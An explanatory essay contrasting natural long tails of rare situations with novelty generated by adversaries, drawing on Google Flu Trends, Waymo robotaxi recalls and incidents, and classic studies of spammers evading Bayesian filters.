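# Natural Long Tails and Adversarially Generated Novelty

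## The stable-world principle and two sources of surprise

Natural long tails and adversarially generated novelty are two sources of the unfamiliar cases on which machine-learning systems go wrong. A natural long tail consists of many situations that nobody arranged, each of them rare, that together occur too often to ignore. Adversarially generated novelty comes from an opponent who gains when the system errs and searches for inputs that make it err. A single failure can look the same in either case, because the system received an unfamiliar input and gave a wrong answer. One well-known argument about the limits of artificial intelligence, by the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, depends on whether a setting is stable and also does not distinguish between the two sources.

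### Learned models and novel inputs

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure sets them so that the outputs match the examples as closely as possible. A model that estimates how common flu is might take counts of search-engine queries, weight them by its parameters, and output a percentage of doctor visits. The examples come from particular years, places and people, and the mix of situations they cover, with their frequencies, is called the training distribution. If every flu epidemic in the data happened in winter, the training distribution contains no summer epidemics, even if the data includes millions of queries.

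Every input differs from past ones in some respect, so it is hard to decide whether a new one is novel. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) makes the answer depend on the task. The framework uses a record of every state of the world the system has met, a function that measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and a threshold of dissimilarity above which a state no longer counts as the same. A separate quantity, regret, measures after the fact how much worse the system did than the best possible action would have done.

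The two measures can disagree. One of their examples is CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When they altered the force of each push, their dissimilarity measure registered the change, but a program still calculating with the old force kept the pole up just as well, as long as the change was within reasonable limits. The term "novelty" is therefore most useful when it is restricted to inputs that differ from the training data in a way that affects the right answer.

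### Risk, uncertainty and the principle

Gigerenzer stated the stable-world principle in his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. In an excerpt published in Behavioral Scientist as *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, he writes that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

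Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, takes the term "uncertainty" from decision theory and contrasts it with risk. Under risk, a decision-maker knows every possible future state, its consequences and its probability, as in a lottery. If only the probabilities are unknown, Gigerenzer calls the situation ambiguity. Under uncertainty, the list of states is incomplete or changes in unforeseen ways, so probabilities cannot be meaningfully assigned to them. Planning a picnic is the standard example. A paper on medical AI, *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, interprets the stable-world principle as two requirements: the observations must make the outcome predictable, and the setting must not change unexpectedly over time.

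Chess and Go are Gigerenzer's standard cases of well-defined, stable problems. He contrasts them with the spread of influenza and most predictions about human behaviour, such as which offenders will reoffend.

### Google Flu Trends

Google presented Flu Trends in 2008 as a way to estimate current flu levels in the United States with a lag of about a day, faster than the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Google's engineers searched about 50 million search terms, tried 450 million candidate algorithms and chose one that used 45 terms. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that the engineers trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its weekly estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. The model was a simple weighted sum, though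 the searching and fitting that produced it were complex.

The first swine flu cases then appeared in March 2009, and the outbreak peaked in October. Flu Trends had been trained on years when flu was high in winter and low in summer, and it underestimated the outbreak for months. The engineers enlarged the model to about 160 terms. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the enlarged version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks, at times by more than half. After two further updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

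Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and their co-authors compared Flu Trends with a rule that needs no fitting. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. They used every week for which Flu Trends predictions exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. Flu accounted for 1.8 percent of visits in an average week. The mean error was 0.38 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.20 for the rule. Excluding the period up to the first update, which included swine flu, left the errors almost unchanged at 0.38 and 0.19, so the result does not depend on one unusual season. It also does not depend much on the CDC's later revisions to its reports, which a forecaster working at the time would not have had. With the first published versions, where they survive, the errors were 0.42 for Flu Trends and 0.27 for the rule.

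In the same study, a linear regression on last week's figure, with two parameters that the researchers re-estimated every week, did about as well as the rule, and slightly better on the first-release data (0.24). An equally simple rule, repeating the figure from the same point in the previous year, had a mean error of 0.73, nearly twice that of Flu Trends. Simplicity alone was therefore not enough, and the winning rule also used recent data. That advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. Gigerenzer reports a later flu study in which no model beat last week's figure one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best three to four weeks ahead.

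### The argument in premises

Gigerenzer does not set his argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. A complex model predicts well only where new cases resemble its data.
2. Some settings keep producing cases that do not.
3. In those settings, a flexible model loses more by fitting accidents of its data than a simple rule loses by ignoring information.

Therefore simple rules or human judgment do better in those settings.

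Premise 1 is the least controversial, at least as a matter of degree, and it still applies to current systems. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the expert report it describes found that general-purpose models perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. The flu illustrates premise 2 because the virus kept changing, and so did the people typing queries, many of whom were healthy and looked up swine flu out of curiosity.

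The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Simple rules can also perform worse on unfamiliar cases, so the conclusion needs a reason why flexible models' performance drops more.

The usual reason is the trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample from one population. Bias is the gap between the average of its predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around their own average. Gigerenzer, in lecture slides also titled *Psychological AI*, gives the sum as

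total error = (bias)² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part that no model can predict. Extra parameters tend to lower bias, because a flexible model can bend to the true pattern, and to raise variance, because it also bends to the quirks of whichever sample it got. Suppose a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 9, while a rigid rule has a bias of 2 and no variance. Noise aside, their errors are 9 and 4, and the rule wins although it is wrong on average. The last-week rule has no parameters to estimate, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues put its variance at zero.

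This explanation is incomplete because the arithmetic assumes that the training samples and the case to predict all come from the same population. It shows how a flexible model can predict worse than a simple one even when the world is stable. In a changing world, a model can also make errors by relying on outdated data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer both quick adaptation and low variance as explanations for their result, but concede that they cannot easily separate the two, partly because Google kept its algorithm secret.

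The econometrician Jennifer Castle thinks that adaptation is what matters. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle (2021) considers a series whose average level jumps after a forecaster has fitted a model. A model built around the old average will be off by roughly the size of the jump every period until someone notices and updates it. The last-week rule is off only once, because the next observation already contains the new level. But each of its forecasts also carries last week's random error, which doubles the error variance. Castle regards fitting a model to accidents in the data as a fault of careless selection that strict statistical thresholds can prevent. With 10,000 candidate variables and a significance level of 0.0001, only one irrelevant variable would be selected on average.

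The failure of the last-year rule supports Castle. It had no parameters either, and it did badly because its one data point was out of date. Castle also points out that repeating the latest figure cannot forecast an epidemic in exponential growth. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* answers her and other critics with a second simple rule, which projects the most recent trend forward. That helps with growth but doesn't address her main point that a complex model that adapts quickly could avoid much of the loss that premise 3 assigns to it. The premise looks safer as a claim about models that nobody updates than about flexible models in general.

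The conclusion also conflates simple rules with human judgment. No human forecaster took part in the flu comparison. In another case Gigerenzer describes, a simple rule predicted which defendants would fail to appear in court using only their age and earlier failures to appear. It matched machine-learning models that used 64 inputs and outperformed professional judges. This is good evidence for simple rules but, if anything, evidence against human judgment.

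### Wiener's two devils

Premise 2 doesn't explain why unfamiliar cases keep coming. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the term "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew a relevant distinction between two possible opponents. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) describes the scientist as playing a game against disorder. In the chapter *Progress and Entropy*, as revised for the 1954 edition, he asks which of two devils is the scientist's opponent.

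The Augustinian devil is named after Augustine, who saw evil as the absence of good. Wiener calls this devil "the measure of our own weakness". Working out how nature behaves may take all our ability, but once we have done it, the answer stays settled, because this devil does not change his policy to confuse us. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw evil as an independent force, wants to win. He bluffs, hides his policy, and changes it as soon as we show signs of having discovered it.

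The two devils call for different habits. A physicist can take as long as he likes over his experiments without fearing that nature will discover his methods and respond, so his success depends on his best moments. An alert adversary will exploit any mistake a chess player makes, so his results depend more on his worst moments than on his best. Wiener admitted to a personal interest in this claim, since he had done effective work in science while carelessness kept spoiling his chess. He also thought that scientists' habit of treating their opponent as honourable tends to make them the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics.

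By this test, Flu Trends faced the Augustinian devil, because its setting changed a great deal but none of the change was a response to the model. Google's model expected flu in winter, but that was not why swine flu arrived in spring, and the people who searched for flu terms out of curiosity were not trying to corrupt a forecast. Rare driving situations are also of this kind. Spam and fraud are different because they come from people who watch what gets through and adjust.

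Gigerenzer's examples include both kinds without marking the difference. In *Psychological AI* he asks why programs that beat the best chess players still struggle with captchas, and in the next sentence why big data failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis. Captchas are hard for programs because people designed them to keep programs out of websites. His *Embodied Heuristics* gives interactions with humans and other animals as an example of uncertainty, without saying whether the other party is hostile. Katsikopoulos and colleagues list both hospital admissions and terrorist attacks among the events that a simple rule predicts well.

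Gigerenzer treats chess as a model of stability because its rules never change, while Wiener treats it as the standard case of facing an opponent. Both are right, which suggests that having fixed rules and having no opponent are separate conditions. "Unstable" may therefore cover both a world that changes independently of the model and one in which someone studies the model and changes the cases in response. If so, we might learn very little about fraud from a result about influenza.

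## Natural long tails: rare situations that nobody arranged

Flu Trends failed partly because influenza and people's search habits changed. But a setting can keep producing cases that are new to a model even if the setting doesn't change, because it contains more kinds of situations than any data set can cover.

Suppose every situation belongs to one of many kinds, and each kind has a fixed chance of being the next to turn up. The setting has a natural long tail if it meets two conditions. First, these chances do not depend on what the model gets wrong. If the model were replaced with one that had entirely different weaknesses, the same situations would turn up just as often. Second, the kinds too rare to appear in the training data have a combined chance large enough to matter. For example, if a hundred thousand kinds each turn up once in ten million encounters, a data set of a million encounters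 would contain fewer than a tenth of them, but all hundred thousand together would make up 1 percent of the model's encounters.

The first condition excludes anyone who deliberately obstructs a robotaxi, since they choose the situation because the car handles it badly. The second depends on the stakes. If 1 percent of cases are unfamiliar, that is a nuisance in a film recommender but alarming in a car. The engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. A record of a million Powerball tickets would probably contain no prize of $1 million or more, even though people buy tickets for those prizes. Severe crashes are also very rare per mile, but they matter more than anything else in the data.

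### Rare objects, gaps and combinations

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes several ways a situation can be missing from training data. In the simplest case, the situation involves a rare object. At naval air stations he has seen stop signs that tell drivers to give way to crossing fighter jets, and few data sets will include one.

A situation can also fall in a gap between familiar conditions. A model trained on dry roads and roads in the rain may have no examples of a damp road after the rain has stopped, and it may arbitrarily treat that road as dry or wet. A frozen or flooded road is worse because it is so different from both sets of examples that the model has no basis for guessing.

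The third form is a new combination of familiar things. Any decent data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but two scenes that combine them can require different responses even when the only essential difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed pole with a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

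A tail can get so long because the features of a situation combine. Thirty yes-or-no features of a street scene can combine in more than a billion ways. Most of the differences between these scenes don't change what a car should do (a pedestrian's umbrella usually doesn't), but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

Koopman uses "edge case" for anything the training data under-represents, including common things that the data collectors happened to miss, so his term is broader than the natural long tail. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow raincoats aren't rare, and a few more weeks of driving could probably have supplied the missing examples. He also holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case.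 On that definition, attributing a failure to an edge case adds nothing to the fact that the car failed, and a list of failures cannot be evidence that driving has a long tail.

### A thin sample of a fixed world

Drift is a change over time in which situations occur or in what the right answer to them is. From a model's inputs alone, it can look the same as a long tail, because both produce unfamiliar inputs. One way to tell them apart is to imagine collecting ten times as much data from the same period and places. If the extra data could have included the troublesome case, the case belongs to the long tail. If no amount of such data could have included it, the world has drifted. The swine flu outbreak of 2009 is an example of drift, because it could not have appeared in search queries from 2003 to 2007, however many were collected. The fighter-jet sign belongs to the long tail, because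 a longer drive around the right naval base would have turned it up.

Long tails and drift need different remedies. Old data stay useful when the world doesn't change, so engineers facing a long tail want as much data as possible from any date. Under drift, recent data are more useful, as with the last-week rule for influenza. That kind of rule doesn't help with a fighter jet on the road, because nothing that happened last week would predict it.

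Real settings often have both drift and a long tail of rare events. Koopman expects the problem of rare events to last beyond the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing and partly because there may be too many rare events to collect even if it didn't. A company can also create drift for its own model by moving into a new city, because its robotaxis then meet a different mix of situations even though the city itself hasn't changed. In Pittsburgh, for example, they would meet the "Pittsburgh left", which Koopman lists, a local custom in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

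### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody can count the kinds of situation that have not yet turned up, but the kinds that have turned up exactly once give an indication of how many are missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

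If a log of 10,000 events contains 400 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next event will be of a kind not in the log is about 400/10,000, or 4 percent.

This works because an event removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. The chance that its kind is absent from the other 9,999 events is 4 percent, since that happens only if the event is one of the 400. If kind *i* has chance *pᵢ*, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* events is the sum over all kinds of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that event number *n* is of a kind absent from the *n* − 1 events before it.

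The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from one fixed mix, so it is less reliable when that mix changes over time. It also depends on how finely events are sorted into kinds. A log that separates "cyclist" from "cyclist carrying a ladder" will have more kinds that appear once. A model may handle many unfamiliar cases well, so a 4 percent chance of something new does not mean a 4 percent chance of a mistake.

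More data will reduce the 4 percent, but perhaps slowly. Suppose that, past the most common kinds of event, frequency falls with the square of rank, so that the 2,000th most common kind occurs a quarter as often as the 1,000th. A log of *n* events will probably include most kinds whose chance is well above 1/*n*. Ten times as much data therefore reaches only about √10, or 3.2, times as far down the ranking, and the combined chance of all rarer kinds shrinks by the same factor. The 4 percent becomes about 1.3 percent after 100,000 events and 0.4 percent after a million. If frequency falls with the power 1.5 of rank instead, ten times as much data only roughly halves the chance. These exponents are assumptions, not measurements of city streets, and the results depend heavily on them. Without a long tail, the chance can be far smaller. With 1,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next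 event is of a new kind is only about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 events.

A growing fleet also encounters more rare situations. If the data and the weekly mileage both grow tenfold under the square law, the share of new encounters falls to about a third, but their number per week roughly triples. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is growing quickly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put its fleet's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened an investigation in October 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). By February 2026, the figure was over four million, according to Waymo (2026). News reports of strange robotaxi failures could therefore become more frequent even as the cars fail less often per mile.

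A clean record does not rule out rare failures. If a failure has not occurred in *n* independent trials, then with 95 percent confidence its rate is at most about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. If a particular failure had never occurred in those miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at 3 per 100 million miles. At four million miles a week, the failure could still happen as often as about once every eight weeks.

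Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate is the same in all of them and will stay the same, and that someone would have noticed a failure. A thousand cars running the same program in the same storm are not a thousand independent trials. A software update can also change the failure rate, so a clean record from one version may not apply to the next.

### School buses

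Drivers in Texas must stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its best-known failure, a series of violations of this rule, to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

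The first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

If this account is right, the original fault did not come from a rare situation. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, and the company had changed its model while the buses and the law stayed the same. Robotaxi failures are therefore poor evidence about the long tail until their causes are known.

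The correction did not end the violations. On 24 November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Topka also asked whether the cars would stay off the road at school times, as the district had requested. A district lawyer quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* said that five of the incidents came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its updates. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November.

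The later incidents are harder to explain away. Education Week (2026) reported 23 incidents in Austin by late January, with violations continuing after the recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was fully in place. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

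At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, and correcting the August fault would not have prevented it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

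A school district also tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, but Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report that the attempt failed. He takes this as a sign that training on an edge case may not fix it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to go from sensor data to driving, leaving engineers no separate rule to correct. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo's recall report gives a more ordinary explanation for the original fault. But if he is right, the Good–Turing figures are too optimistic as a guide to safety, because they measure how soon a kind of situation will appear in the data, and a model can still get it wrong after that.

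### Floods and roadworks

Flooded roads fit the description of a long tail better. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the road might be impassable but responded wrongly, by slowing down and driving in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo says the defect is that on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping.

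On the same day, as a first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent solution. Such a restriction keeps rare situations away from the model instead of teaching the model to handle them, and it protects cars only on the roads and in the weather that someone thought to exclude. A month later Waymo suspended service in six cities after cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). One car stopped in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another pause, in the San Francisco Bay Area in November, on a day when robotaxis blocked traffic on flooded streets.

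Roadworks caused a similar sequence. On one day in April, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the cars in June and returned to the freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways in November after further incidents, including one in which three cars entered a closure near Burlingame.

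Construction zones are common, but their layouts vary widely, so the problem may be a tail of separate combinations that would need many corrections. It may also be one general weakness that shows up in many layouts and that a single correction could remove. It is unclear from the public documents which is true.

### Why one event can stop many cars

The number of cars that fail on a single day matters as much as the failure itself. Human drivers make mistakes too, but their experience and habits differ, whereas cars that run the same program are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. A failure that affects one car on each of seven days has the same yearly rate as one that affects seven cars in a morning, but the second is much harder for a city or a company to deal with.

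The clearest case is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

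The county's transportation authority describes a much worse situation in its summary of a public hearing (SFCTA, 2026). More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A dark traffic light is a familiar object, and one of them would have caused little trouble. Thousands can create more requests for help than remote workers can handle promptly, as some illustrative arithmetic shows. Waymo reported about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 30 cars will need help at any moment, and the number will almost never rise above 50, so 70 workers are plenty. But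 if one event makes 1,500 cars need help at the same time, and each request takes half a minute, the last car waits more than ten minutes even if all 70 workers do nothing else.

Other links between the cars made the problem worse. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it may have weakened the connection to remote help just as the cars needed that help more. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that freeing them could require moving particular cars first. This is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. The blocking also slightly breaks the first condition in the definition of a natural long tail, because the cars' own failures created difficult situations for other cars, though nobody had planned it.

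Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems right for the traffic lights. But how often a car should ask for help is a design decision, and Waymo responded by changing it. The company said it would give cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

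### Remote assistance

Koopman thinks the industry has already conceded, by using remote workers, that it cannot collect every edge case. In his view, robotaxis are not viable for general use without such workers, except within tight operating limits. People also meet situations they have never seen before, but they can often tell that something is odd and slow down while they work it out. He once slowed for a dog in the middle of the road because something about the scene felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He would have driven into the leash if he hadn't slowed down.

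He gives four conditions for remote help to be safe:

- The car has to ask for help when it needs it.
- The remote worker has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The worker needs enough time and enough control to resolve it.
- Something has to limit the harm when the worker is wrong.

The failures of 2025 and 2026 suggest that these are real constraints. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, nothing prompts it to send a query, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in precisely the situations they weren't trained on. In the power cut, cars sent queries but had to wait for answers. In Austin on 12 January, a car sent an appropriate query but received an incorrect answer.

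Waymo describes a more limited role for its remote staff, telling Congress that they advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. The company's figures partly support this. With 70 workers on duty at any time and 400,000 rides a week, the staff have less than two minutes for each ride even if they are never idle, so they cannot be doing much of the driving.

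But the amount of help does not show how important it is. A worker who spends ten seconds on a question about a school bus can decide whether the car passes it. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, and all of them claimed that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) considers the Austin incident a reason to doubt this. It is hard to see how the claim could hold in general, since a car requests help when its software cannot settle a question, and it often has no independent way to check the answer.

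Koopman's stronger claim, that no company will exhaust the tail in the foreseeable future, is difficult to test from outside. The arithmetic makes it plausible, but as he says, a company only needs to cover enough of the tail to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks even this is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. The use of remote workers does not prove him right, because a cautious company would also use them for decisions its software would nearly always get right. Waymo says it set up its confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Fewer requests per mile would support Waymo's view, provided the cars did not make more mistakes.

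## Adversarially generated novelty: how opponents find what a model gets wrong

The first condition for a natural long tail is that the chance of each situation does not depend on what the model gets wrong. Flooded roads meet this condition because roads don't flood more often when robotaxis handle floods badly. Spammers break it by wording their messages to exploit the weaknesses of spam filters, so if the filters had different weaknesses, the messages would be different too.

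Adversarially generated novelty consists of new inputs that an opponent produces by searching for a model's errors. It requires four conditions:

- Someone gains when the model errs.
- That party can choose the model's inputs or alter them.
- It gets some feedback on which inputs passed.
- It can try again.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, explain why this is different from drift. Methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but they don't let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". (A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail.)

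### What happens when a condition weakens

Searching for a model's mistakes is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost. In the formal model that Dalvi and colleagues use, spammers disguise a message only if the disguise costs less than they gain by getting it through. Making disguises more expensive or successes less profitable therefore prevents some searches. Automation has the opposite effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that it makes phishing, in which messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. When a program can do in seconds what took a criminal an hour, more targets may be worth pursuing.

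Opponents can't choose their inputs freely, because each input must still serve their purpose. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* describes early spam that spelled a drug's name "V1agra" or "V i a g r a", which most readers understood and simple word-blocking software might miss. But a spammer who removes every hint of the product can't sell it. Opponents produce new variations more slowly when the filter relies on features they can't change without making the message ineffective.

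In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, found that feedback matters a great deal. POPFile was a Bayesian filter, which learned from a user's own mail how strongly each word indicates spam. The programmer Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that such filters were hard to fool because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for every recipient and spammers can't know them. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through.

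He then gave the imaginary spammer feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender when someone has received the message. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its random words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images defeats the attack, because the sender no longer learns which words worked.

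Graham-Cumming considered even the successful attack impractical, since it took 10,000 messages to learn about one person's filter. An attacker needs far fewer messages per victim when one filter protects millions of people. A spammer can also open an account with a large email provider, send messages to it and see whether they reach the inbox, so providers can't cut off feedback completely.

Finally, a search needs repeated attempts. If each new variant has an independent chance *q* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* variants passes is

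1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1 in 1,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99 percent chance. Sending email costs so little that an opponent can make thousands of attempts. Someone with one stolen bank card gets fewer, because the bank may block the card after the first suspicious payment. An opponent who gets no feedback will still succeed occasionally by repeating attempts, but can't tell which variant to use again.

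### From a working variant to a retrained filter

Suppose a company deploys a spam filter for ten million mailboxes. It blocks nearly all the spam in circulation because the engineers trained it on that spam. Spammers notice that replies have almost stopped, so they write variants and send them to accounts they control. The filter blocks most of these, but it misses one that moves the sales pitch into an attached document.

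The spammer now sends that variant to everyone, at perhaps 50,000 copies an hour, and competitors who receive it begin imitating it. After six hours, the engineers have enough examples from recipients' reports to retrain the filter and distribute the update. By then 300,000 copies have arrived. The variant stops working, and the spammers go back to testing new ones.

These 300,000 failures are correlated because all the mailboxes share one filter. A message that fools it once will probably fool it everywhere, and the spammer sends that message because it worked. Robotaxis that share software can also fail together. A spammer can cause such failures at will, but in San Francisco it took a substation fire to put many robotaxis in the same difficulty on the same day.

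The damage depends on how quickly the company responds. If it had retrained the filter in three hours instead of six, half as many copies would have arrived, even though the filter had the same weakness. The engineers would not have learned of the weakness from old mail, because nobody had any reason to send that variant before the filter existed.

Spammers also copy methods that may not work. Adding random text to spam had nearly always failed against POPFile. Yet in an article posted to the Information Security News mailing list in January 2004, Anthony Baxter, a developer of the Bayesian filter SpamBayes, said that at least half the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until recently, he had seen only one or two such messages a week.

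Adding random words to spam may have worked better against some filters than others. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 test by Greg Wittel and Felix Wu in which 100 random words were enough to get spam past SpamBayes, but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test emails had very little of the header information that filters normally use. The spread of a method therefore shows that spammers believe it works, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

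### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues calculated how badly a filter could do against an opponent who played perfectly. They used naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time, which adds up evidence from separate words. The contribution of each word is

ln(share of spam that contains it / share of legitimate mail that contains it),

and the filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "free" appears in 40 percent of spam and 4 percent of legitimate mail. It then contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. If "syntax" appears in 30 percent of legitimate messages on a linguistics mailing list and 0.3 percent of spam, it contributes about −4.6. One mention of syntax therefore cancels two words as incriminating as "free". (The filter also takes some evidence from words that are absent, which this example ignores.)

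The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. The simulated spammer knew everything about the filter, gained 20 points for each spam message that passed and lost one point for each word added or replaced. In another version, the spammer lost points by the character instead and could add up to 200 characters. Dalvi and colleagues compared the ordinary filter with one that anticipated these changes. The results below are for a penalty for blocking a legitimate message that was ten times the penalty for missing spam.

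| What the spammer did | Spam the ordinary filter missed (of 481) | Spam the adversary-aware filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Added up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Added up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

For each message that looks innocent, the adversary-aware filter finds the spam messages that a spammer could most easily have turned into it, and counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. This recovered everything the filter had lost to added words, but not everything it had lost to synonyms. This may be because a synonym replaces an incriminating word, while added words leave the incriminating ones in place.

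Both columns assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Real spammers have to discover a filter's weak points, so they would rarely reach 481 out of 481. Real filters would rarely do as well as the adversary-aware one, because its designers had written the list of tricks it was defending against. Dalvi and colleagues accept this, and expect that such filters will always need regular human intervention.

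They also ran the version with added words for many rounds. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. In one round, the spammer added the most innocent words, which made them common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer dropped them in the next round. They then appeared only in legitimate mail, so the filter, retrained again, began to treat them as innocent, and the spammer could use them once more.

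Discarding old data makes sense under ordinary drift but can be a mistake against an opponent. A trick may have disappeared from recent data only because the filter was stopping it, and if the engineers retrain the filter on recent data alone, the trick becomes novel to it again.

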